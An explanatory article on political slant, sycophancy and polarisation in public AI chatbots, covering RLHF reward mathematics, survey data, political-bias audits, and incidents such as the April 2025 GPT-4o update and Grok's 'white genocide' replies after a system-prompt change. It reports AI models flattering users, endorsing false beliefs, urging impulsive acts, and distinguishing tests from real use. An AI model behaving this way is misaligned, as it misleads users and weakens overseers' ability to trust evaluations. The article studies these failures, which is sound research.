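# Bias, sycophancy and polarisation in public AI chatbots

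## What bias, polarisation and sycophancy mean for a chatbot

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let the public converse with a language model. People ask them about candidates and wars, and about quarrels with a spouse or a boss. Researchers study whether the answers lean towards one political side, whether they flatter the person asking (sycophancy), and whether they vary with that person's sex, race or background. They also study whether reading the answers changes people's opinions. Researchers can measure slant and sycophancy by scoring the answers alone, but polarisation is a property of a population, so establishing it requires data on people.

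A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model's reply in a chat depends on all the text before it. That text includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. It may also include memory, which is material the product carries over from the user's earlier conversations.

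A chatbot can use memory without the user noticing. ChatGPT draws on past conversations even when the user never asked it to remember anything, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University. Even with memory off, models often receive the user's full name, general location and usage data. Two people who type the same question may therefore give the model different inputs.

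### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean political slant, the degree to which an answer favours one political side. An outright voting recommendation is the crudest form. Slant can also come from the order of the arguments, the omission of facts, or the choice between "estate tax" and "death tax".

Bias can also mean unequal treatment of groups of people. A chatbot is biased in this sense if it advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man with the same CV, or gives worse medical advice to users who write in a particular dialect. This differs from slant, which concerns the treatment of parties or viewpoints. Equal treatment is hard to define because reasonable criteria of fairness can conflict.

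A chatbot could be politically slanted yet treat all users equally, if it gave everyone the same strongly partisan answer. It could also balance every policy question and still serve some groups worse. The research literature often calls both faults "bias". For example, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on racist and sexist output and, a page later, earlier work on left-leaning political positions.

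Personalisation, which means adapting answers to the user, combines the two. Suppose a chatbot's answers lean one point left for left-wing users and one point right for right-wing users. Its average slant is zero, so it would pass an audit that only averaged across users. Yet every user has received a slanted answer, and the two groups have received different ones.

### Sycophancy and mere agreement

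Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of merit. A chatbot that agrees that the Earth is round is not being sycophantic, because the claim is true. A clean test is to repeat a question, changing only the user's stated opinion, and check whether the answer changes to match.

In an early and looser test, Nehring and colleagues gave five models 333 opinionated statements they had adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, and coded each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On average the models agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. The models are now several generations old (the ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5), so the numbers are out of date. The design also mixes sycophancy with the models' own leanings. Of the statements, 199 favoured the cause in question and 134 opposed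 it, so a model that backed every cause and never deferred to the user would have scored about 1.5, which is close to the lowest result and well below the average. The models probably did defer to users somewhat, but the ratio overstates how much.

The paper also warns that models which echo their users could create a risk of polarisation and radicalisation. This effect on people is a conjecture, because the experiment measured only the models' replies.

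Sycophancy also occurs outside politics. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice. If a user describes one side of a family dispute and the chatbot says they are entirely in the right, the chatbot is being sycophantic.

### Four users and three kinds of change

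Ideological polarisation is growing distance between groups' positions on issues. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between political groups, whatever their positions. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting their rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Affective polarisation can grow while ideological polarisation shrinks, as when parties converge on tax policy but their supporters come to loathe each other. Attitude extremity is the distance between one person's opinion and the midpoint of the scale used to measure it.

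A small example shows why these terms need separating. Four users hold positions of −3, −1, +1 and +3 on a scale from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right). Their mean is 0. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5.

| Change | New positions | Mean | Variance | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3, −1, +1, +3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Add 1 to everyone | −2, 0, +2, +4 | +1 | 5 | 2 |
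| Multiply by 1.5 | −4.5, −1.5, +1.5, +4.5 | 0 | 11.25 | 3 |
| Halve | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |

A chatbot with the same rightward slant for everyone, and equal power to persuade everyone, would add 1 to every user's position. That could decide an election, but it wouldn't polarise opinion, because users would be as far apart as before. A persuasive, sycophantic chatbot would multiply each position by 1.5, because it would give users more reasons for the side they already favour, and those who start further out would move more. A chatbot would halve each position if it gave each user the best opposing case, or helped the two sides find terms both could accept.

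In practice, a chatbot's behaviour need not match its effects so neatly. If the slanted chatbot persuades only the people who disagree with it, the two left-wing users move up by 1 and the others don't move. The variance falls to 3.25, so the users have converged. If instead left-wing users choose a left-leaning chatbot, right-wing users choose a right-leaning one, and each chatbot moves its users by 1 in the direction of its slant, the positions become −4, −2, +2 and +4. The variance doubles to 10, even though neither chatbot flattered anyone.

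Americans use some chatbots much more than others. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the full results of the February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Because ChatGPT is so far ahead, a slant in it would act more like a shared influence on many people than like rival partisan channels pushing their audiences in different directions.

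Sycophancy can also leave the variance at 5, because a user who hears their existing opinion praised may enjoy the conversation without changing that opinion. The table doesn't measure affective polarisation, which could rise even if all four users' opinions stayed the same.

### What like-minded groups do, and whether a chatbot is like one

Concerns about agreeable chatbots draw on earlier research into group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after discussion. James Stoner, then a graduate student at MIT, began this research in 1961. He gave people written dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a promising but shaky new company, and asked what odds of success they would require. After discussion, groups settled on riskier choices than their members had made alone. Other dilemmas later produced a shift towards caution, and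 psychologists concluded that the direction depended on which way the group already leaned.

The effect also appeared in political attitudes. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) found that French students who mildly favoured Charles de Gaulle and mildly disfavoured Americans held both opinions more strongly after discussing them. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) put American high-school students into groups that were relatively high or low in racial prejudice, and discussion widened the gap between the groups.

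If the four users are split into two like-minded pairs, and each pair talks until its members agree on a position slightly beyond their average, the pairs end up at −2.5 and +2.5. The variance across all four users rises from 5 to 6.25, even though the members of each pair now agree and the user who began at −3 has moved towards the centre.

Psychologists offered two main explanations. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the same side, but each knows different ones, so discussion gives everyone new reasons to move further toward that side. In a 1975 experiment, they told participants what other people had chosen. Participants' opinions shifted if they could then think through arguments about that choice, but not if they had to write about something else.

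The rival explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers, so they move further towards it when they learn that others hold it more strongly than they had assumed. In support, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt (1967) found that groups shifted when members showed one another their choices without exchanging arguments, though less than after full discussion. Daniel Isenberg concluded in his 1986 review of the experiments that both processes operate and that arguments have the larger effect.

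The argument explanation largely applies to a private conversation with a chatbot too. A group of students can share only the arguments its members know, but a language model can produce arguments for nearly any position. If it gives only one side, that must be the result of selection, whether through a slant in the model, an instruction in the system prompt, or the user's own request for "reasons why rent control fails". If people change their opinions because of the arguments they encounter, empty praise should have little effect. A fluent list of reasons new to the user should have more, with or without flattery.

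Social comparison fits less well, because a private chat has no audience and a chatbot is not a peer whose opinion shows what the group thinks. The mechanism may still apply in part. A chatbot can tell users what most people think, accurately or not, and Nehring and colleagues observe that exchanges with a language model mimic social conversation, so some users may respond to its approval much as they would to a person's.

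Agreement can also polarise people by making them more confident. Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) found that people took more extreme positions after learning that others shared their opinion. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is no evidence that a user is right, because the chatbot would have endorsed the opposite view too, but a user who sees only their own conversation has little way of knowing that.

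The analogy also fails in a way that makes the chatbot look worse. In the paired example, the user at −3 had a partner at −1, who drew them back a little. An agreeable chatbot does not draw that user back. The group studies cannot show whether people actually become more extreme when they talk alone to such a chatbot, so that question needs its own experiments.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

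Estimates for the United States range from 8% to 40% of adults. The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic non-profit organisation, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares the two and attributes the gap to "how you ask".

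Pew's question covered only people who *are using* *chatbots* for information about *the 2026 elections*. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about tariffs in the spring, or about the 2024 candidates, could truthfully answer no. The Princeton group describes both figures as the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information, which would include past elections and tools other than chatbots. It might also include the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In February, 60% of adults told Pew that they read these summaries.

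Pew Research Center's surveys about news show that the answer options alone can greatly change the result. In February 2026 Pew asked chatbot users, yes or no, whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August it offered four options, and Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 3% of adults answered "often", 12% "sometimes", 20% "rarely" and 65% "never". The first three groups add up to 35%, nearly three times the February figure. Growth in use cannot explain most of the difference, because the same four options had already produced a figure of 25% in 2025. It seems that many people who would answer no to a yes-or-no question will choose "rarely" when it is offered.

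Other polls fit this reading. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally, close to the figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, which reports a Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, found that only 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. So 8% is a fair estimate of deliberate use for one election shortly before the vote, and about 40% is plausible for any political use, most of it probably infrequent.

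The 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information are younger than average and mostly want facts. A news report on the Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives the share as 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is roughly 3% of all adults. These breakdowns are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

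## How training and product settings produce slant and agreement

Slant or sycophancy can enter a chatbot's answers during pretraining, when the model first learns from a large body of writing, or during later tuning such as RLHF. It can also come from the system prompt, retrieved web pages and memory, which the finished product supplies to the model as text. The source affects how easily a company can remove the problem, because an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while changing the model itself takes more training.

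### Pretraining and the language of parties

A pretrained model gives higher probability to wording that resembles its training text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts a text with perplexity. If the text has L tokens (words or word fragments) and the model gives the whole text probability P, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

If a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the text's probability, P, is 1/64. The base-2 logarithm of P is −6, or −3 per word, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

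In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) used this measure to test whether models predict some parties' language better than others'. They tested ten models, five pretrained ones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and the tuned version of each. The texts were party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and proceedings of the European Parliament, in 37 languages. Longer passages are easier to predict, so for the manifestos and national debates they sampled texts of similar length from each party.

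They also ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how predictable their manifestos were per character, a measure closely related to perplexity. The worst-predicted family got 0 points and the best-predicted got 4, so a model that favoured no family would average 2.0 for each. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study.

| Party family | Before tuning | After tuning |
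|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The other four pairs of models gave similar results, with nationalist parties always last. Conservatives did better than both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left. In the European Parliament, the two big mainstream groups, centre-left and centre-right, had the lowest perplexity, while the Greens and the liberals had much higher perplexity. Contrary to the main finding, Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a right-wing Eurosceptic group that included the UK Independence Party and Italy's Northern League, had a perplexity of 17.9 on the pretrained Llama 70B, almost level with the centre-right's 17.8. The figure for members who belonged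 to no group, many of them from the far right, was 21.7.

Tuning barely changed any of this. Across the eight European groups, perplexity before and after tuning correlated at about 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models. Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's political fairness stems from pretraining, which is right for the kind of fairness they measured. Low probability matters in practice, because the models also translated the poorly predicted groups less well. But it doesn't show that a model would argue against nationalists if asked about immigration. Nationalist manifestos may be rarer in the training data or use more unusual phrasing, and nobody outside the companies can check because they don't disclose that data. Lerner and Yvon also note that a developer can trivially tune a model to give a chosen answer to a chosen question. So pretraining seems to leave a lasting difference in how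 fluently a model handles each party's language, while later tuning can still change the positions in its answers.

### How a small preference among raters becomes a strong habit

In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that fits those choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

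P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If a share p of raters prefers A, the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if a user states a false belief and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher.

The developer next tunes the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. In the usual formulation, tuning maximises

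average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the tuned model gives, and it equals zero if tuning changed nothing. β is the price of moving away from the starting model. The optimum has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis (their β is the inverse of the one here, so 0.1 becomes 10):

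new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57.7, so the tuned model agrees 98.3% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction.

The optimum is 98.3% rather than 60% because the objective rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring answer, not for reproducing the raters' split. Moving from 50% to 60% would raise the average reward by 0.041 and add a KL penalty of 0.002. Moving from 50% to 98.3% raises the reward by 0.196 and adds a penalty of 0.061, a much larger net gain. Going from 98.3% to 100% would add slightly more penalty than reward. The next table gives the tuned model's rate of agreement for other values, again from a 50/50 start.

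| Raters who prefer agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The first row shows that if most raters prefer the correction, the same procedure almost eliminates agreement. RLHF exaggerates whatever lean the ratings contain and has no built-in tendency to flatter.

The example assumes that only two answers are possible, that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the raters' verdict is the only reward. None of these assumptions holds exactly. For instance, a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores fits those preferences. The assumption that the raters' verdict is the only reward probably matters most. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with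 sycophancy* (2025) describes combining signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A correctness signal that gave the correction an advantage of more than 0.405 would reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the model is confident of the facts before tuning, whatever the user believes. With the numbers above, however, it has to be very confident. A model that agreed 10% of the time before tuning would agree 87% of the time afterwards, and one that began at 1% would rise to 37%. Only a model that began at about 0.01% would stay below 1%.

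### Whether raters do prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared, used a language model to label how the answers differed, and fitted a regression to find which differences predicted people's choices. According to Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The study showed that real preference data contained a bias that could encourage sycophancy in models trained on it, but the models it used, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

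Shapira and colleagues tested reward models by adding a hint of the user's opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking whether the model was sure.

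On most prompts the reward favoured the correction, so training on it would push the model towards accuracy. But there were enough exceptions to matter, and the researchers confirmed that these exceptions predict behaviour. They had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version before it. One weakness of the scoring experiment is that the researchers told a model whether to endorse or correct, so its answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

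Counting how often agreement wins can mislead, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model can give one correction or ten agreeing answers. Nine of the ten each beat the correction with 55% of raters, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 5%. The average agreeing answer then scores below the correction, so very gentle tuning would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Under stronger tuning, with β at 0.1, a model that agreed 50% of the time beforehand learns to avoid the crude answer and ends up agreeing 87% of the time. A reward model that gives clumsy flattery low scores can therefore still train a model to flatter skilfully.

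This process can also create political slant even if no rater favours a party. A rater may reward agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next. Shapira and colleagues point out that the reward model can learn from both ratings that agreement is good, so collecting ratings from both sides of an issue doesn't solve the problem.

### Training changes that reduce sycophancy

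*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. On its account, a choice between two answers loses much of what raters care about, but agreement survives as a superficial sign of quality. The paper recommends instead training a model on what it must not do. The argument is partly right. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the bias remains even with unlimited data, because the reward model has correctly learned what raters prefer. But better ratings could still help. If enough raters chose the correction, RLHF would suppress agreement, as it does in the 40% row of the table.

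Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and independent raters would share the user's misconception less often. They have not tested this conjecture.

Another remedy leaves the ratings alone and subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size keeps the tuned model no more sycophantic than the starting model, and as close to the ordinary RLHF result as that limit allows. In the 60/40 example, the right size is 0.405. This exactly cancels the raters' preference, so the tuned model agrees half the time, as it did at the start. The penalty prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there, though a larger penalty could.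 Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty experimentally, but Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman (2024) had already shown that subtracting a measured agreement signal from the reward makes the selected answers less sycophantic.

Penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs requires a reliable detector of agreement, which can be as subtle as accepting the framing of a loaded question. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Political opinions are harder still to handle this way, because "taxes should be higher" is neither true nor false in the way that a trivia answer is. Penalising all agreement with opinions would produce a chatbot that contradicts everyone. A more suitable target is an answer that doesn't change with the user's stated view. Jerry Wei and colleagues used a related idea when they tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion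 was unrelated to the right answer.

Developers can also replace some human judgments with written rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, describes tuning the model towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic still hires people to choose between answers, so the rules don't fully replace human preferences. People also have to write the rules, and a rule about how to handle contested questions can introduce its own slant.

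### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows how the balance between several reward signals can fail. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

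The update combined several changes to training, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the worked example's terms, OpenAI had given more weight to the raters' 0.405 and less to whatever opposed it.

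Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, an arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be the worst. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the new signal.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. A small number of users tried the model and liked it, but people in experiments also tend to rate sycophantic answers highly, so this test repeated the error in the reward. Automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the user data were good. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and said that behaviour problems could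 block a future launch even if user tests looked good.

### System prompts and Grok's "white genocide" replies

OpenAI's overnight repair worked because the model reads the system prompt before every answer. A bad instruction there takes effect just as quickly. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The 'genocide' is a false claim that white people there are the target of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast's account that asked for a player's statistics.

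In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change, which the company said violated its policies, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction accompanied every question, so it could also influence answers on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted the change had bypassed its normal review of prompts.

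When a user asked Grok about its obsession with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to Space Daily. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Here xAI's statement supports Grok's claim that there was an instruction, but the company denies having authorised it, and outsiders cannot independently establish whether it did.

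xAI promised to make Grok's system prompts public, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it then posted the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication helps outsiders to spot a crude political instruction, but it reveals nothing about slant from pretraining or RLHF. Nor does a stricter review help if the company itself approves a harmful instruction. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had changed its instructions, and the company removed a directive from the system prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. On that view, an instruction makes certain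 kinds of text from the training data more likely, and its author may not foresee which.

### Retrieved pages and remembered conversations

When a chatbot searches the web, it turns the conversation into a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The model then writes an answer using text from some of them. Searching can correct outdated knowledge, but it also makes the answer depend on which outlets appear in the results and in what order. Even a model with no slant of its own would produce a one-sided summary if all its sources came from one side.

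The user's wording can cause the same problem. Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky (2025) found that people searching for information often choose terms that reflect what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine effects". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites that work as evidence that search engines can reinforce beliefs simply by returning what people ask for. A chatbot that copies the user's framing into its search query would inherit the bias. Using a broader query, or adding a second one phrased the opposite way, would reduce the bias without changing the model.

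A chatbot's memory can give the model opinions that the user didn't state in the current question. If a user complained about immigration last month and now asks a neutral question about border policy, the model may receive the complaint along with the question, and RLHF may have made it more likely to agree with that view. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

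### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy was still common in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2025) added a mistaken opinion to a question, in the form "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the error 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate for any family was 46.6%.

The companies' own tests suggest progress since then. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is what one would expect if training a model to agree less sometimes makes it too critical, though comparing two models can't prove a trade-off.

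Political slant needs a separate test, because a model can stop deferring to users and still favour one party. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

These results show what the models write in tests, which newer models are increasingly able to recognise. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The GPT-4o update had passed its tests, and its faults became obvious only once the public was using it.

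## Audits that put the same political questions to many chatbots

An audit asks several chatbots, or the language models behind them, a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that the model behind ChatGPT gave the most one-sided answers of any it tested. That summer, a team in Sweden found OpenAI's model the most balanced of six. Both results can be right, because the auditors set different tasks, allowed answers of different lengths and counted different things as slant. All these audits examine what chatbots write, and one also records how readers judge the text, but none tests whether reading it changes anyone's opinion.

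### Thirty words on a contested question

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test in which the Post asked each model more than two dozen questions about American politics. In a system prompt, the newspaper told the model to use no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade level and avoid the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

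OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a question on which no other model offered an argument in favour. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave 12 left-leaning answers for every right-leaning one.

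OpenAI objected that it could not replicate the findings, and Google that it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The Post used developer access, which can behave differently from the consumer product, so a failure to replicate doesn't show that the Post made a mistake. Anthropic argued that most people do not use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more space for context.

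The complaint about space is only partly convincing, because a balanced answer can fit in 30 words. "Supporters say a wealth tax would fund public services and reduce inequality; opponents say it would drive investment abroad and cost too much to collect" takes 25, and Gemini nearly always gave a similarly balanced answer. The limit does leave only about 15 words for each side, and the ban on the first person rules out the most natural way to decline ("I don't take sides on this"). The limit is useful for showing what a model leaves out when it can't include everything, but it doesn't show how one-sided a 300-word answer would be.

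Older audits restricted the answers more tightly. Many used the Political Compass, an online quiz in which respondents can only agree or disagree with each proposition. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models often answered differently when they could reply in their own words, and that small changes in wording also altered the results.

To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort the answers. The model's sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a fluke in a single answer, but they still depend on a small number of questions. If there were 30 questions, drawn at random from all political questions, the 95% confidence interval around 80% would run from about 63% to 90%. They weren't a random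 sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Ten thousand Americans as judges

The Post took its questions and most of its system prompt from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They had asked for longer answers than the Post did and had members of the public score them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 topics. They compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

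Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Google and OpenAI came out at opposite ends in both tests, even though the answers in this one were longer and thousands of readers judged them instead of one reporter, so the Post's word limit is unlikely to explain its ranking. The tests are not fully independent, because both used the same questions and banned the first person.

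Perceived slant depends on where readers think the centre lies. If most Americans placed it further right than a political scientist would, a balanced answer would look left-leaning to them. Partisan grievance is a less likely explanation. Robert Vallone and colleagues showed in 1985 that pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers of the same television news each thought it hostile to their own side. If the same thing had happened here, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right. The researchers claim only to have measured how the models' default slant looks to users, whatever the companies' motives, as they said in reply to a statement from OpenAI in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

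They also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. A chatbot's default slant therefore depends partly on the instructions it is given.

### Helping both sides equally

A model can favour one side when asked for its view and still be equally useful to campaigners on both sides. Suppose two models receive the same three requests about lowering the voting age to 16, a change that left-wing parties usually support.

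| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Write the case for votes at 16" | A strong essay | A strong essay |
| "Write the case against votes at 16" | An equally strong essay | Three thin bullet points |
| "Should 16-year-olds have the vote?" | "Yes. They work and pay tax, so they deserve a say." | One good argument for each side |
| Verdict from comparing the two essays | Even-handed | Biased |
| Verdict from the direct question | Left-leaning | Balanced |

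One chatbot might treat activists fairly but give undecided voters one-sided answers, while another does the reverse. An audit that uses only one kind of request would detect the bias in only one of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests for the fault in Model B. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with matching requests from opposing political perspectives in each pair. The nine types of task included persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories, with some direct requests for an opinion. A language model then judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally deep, engaged and well supported.

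Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Scores were much lower on a separate measure, the share of answers that acknowledged an opposing view. Opus 4.1 scored highest at 46%, and Grok 4 scored 34%. So a model can score very well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays.

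The comparison slightly favours some products. Claude had its usual system prompt, which told it to be balanced on political subjects, and Grok and Llama had theirs, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic itself found that system prompts can change the result appreciably, so GPT-5's 89% may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was at the time. Gemini scored highest without one.

More recent scores exist only for Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from fairer treatment of requests for humorous stories with a political point and for attempts to change the user's mind. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With scores this close to 100%, the test is no longer much use for telling which of the best models is fairer, and it was never designed to detect a default lean like Model A's.

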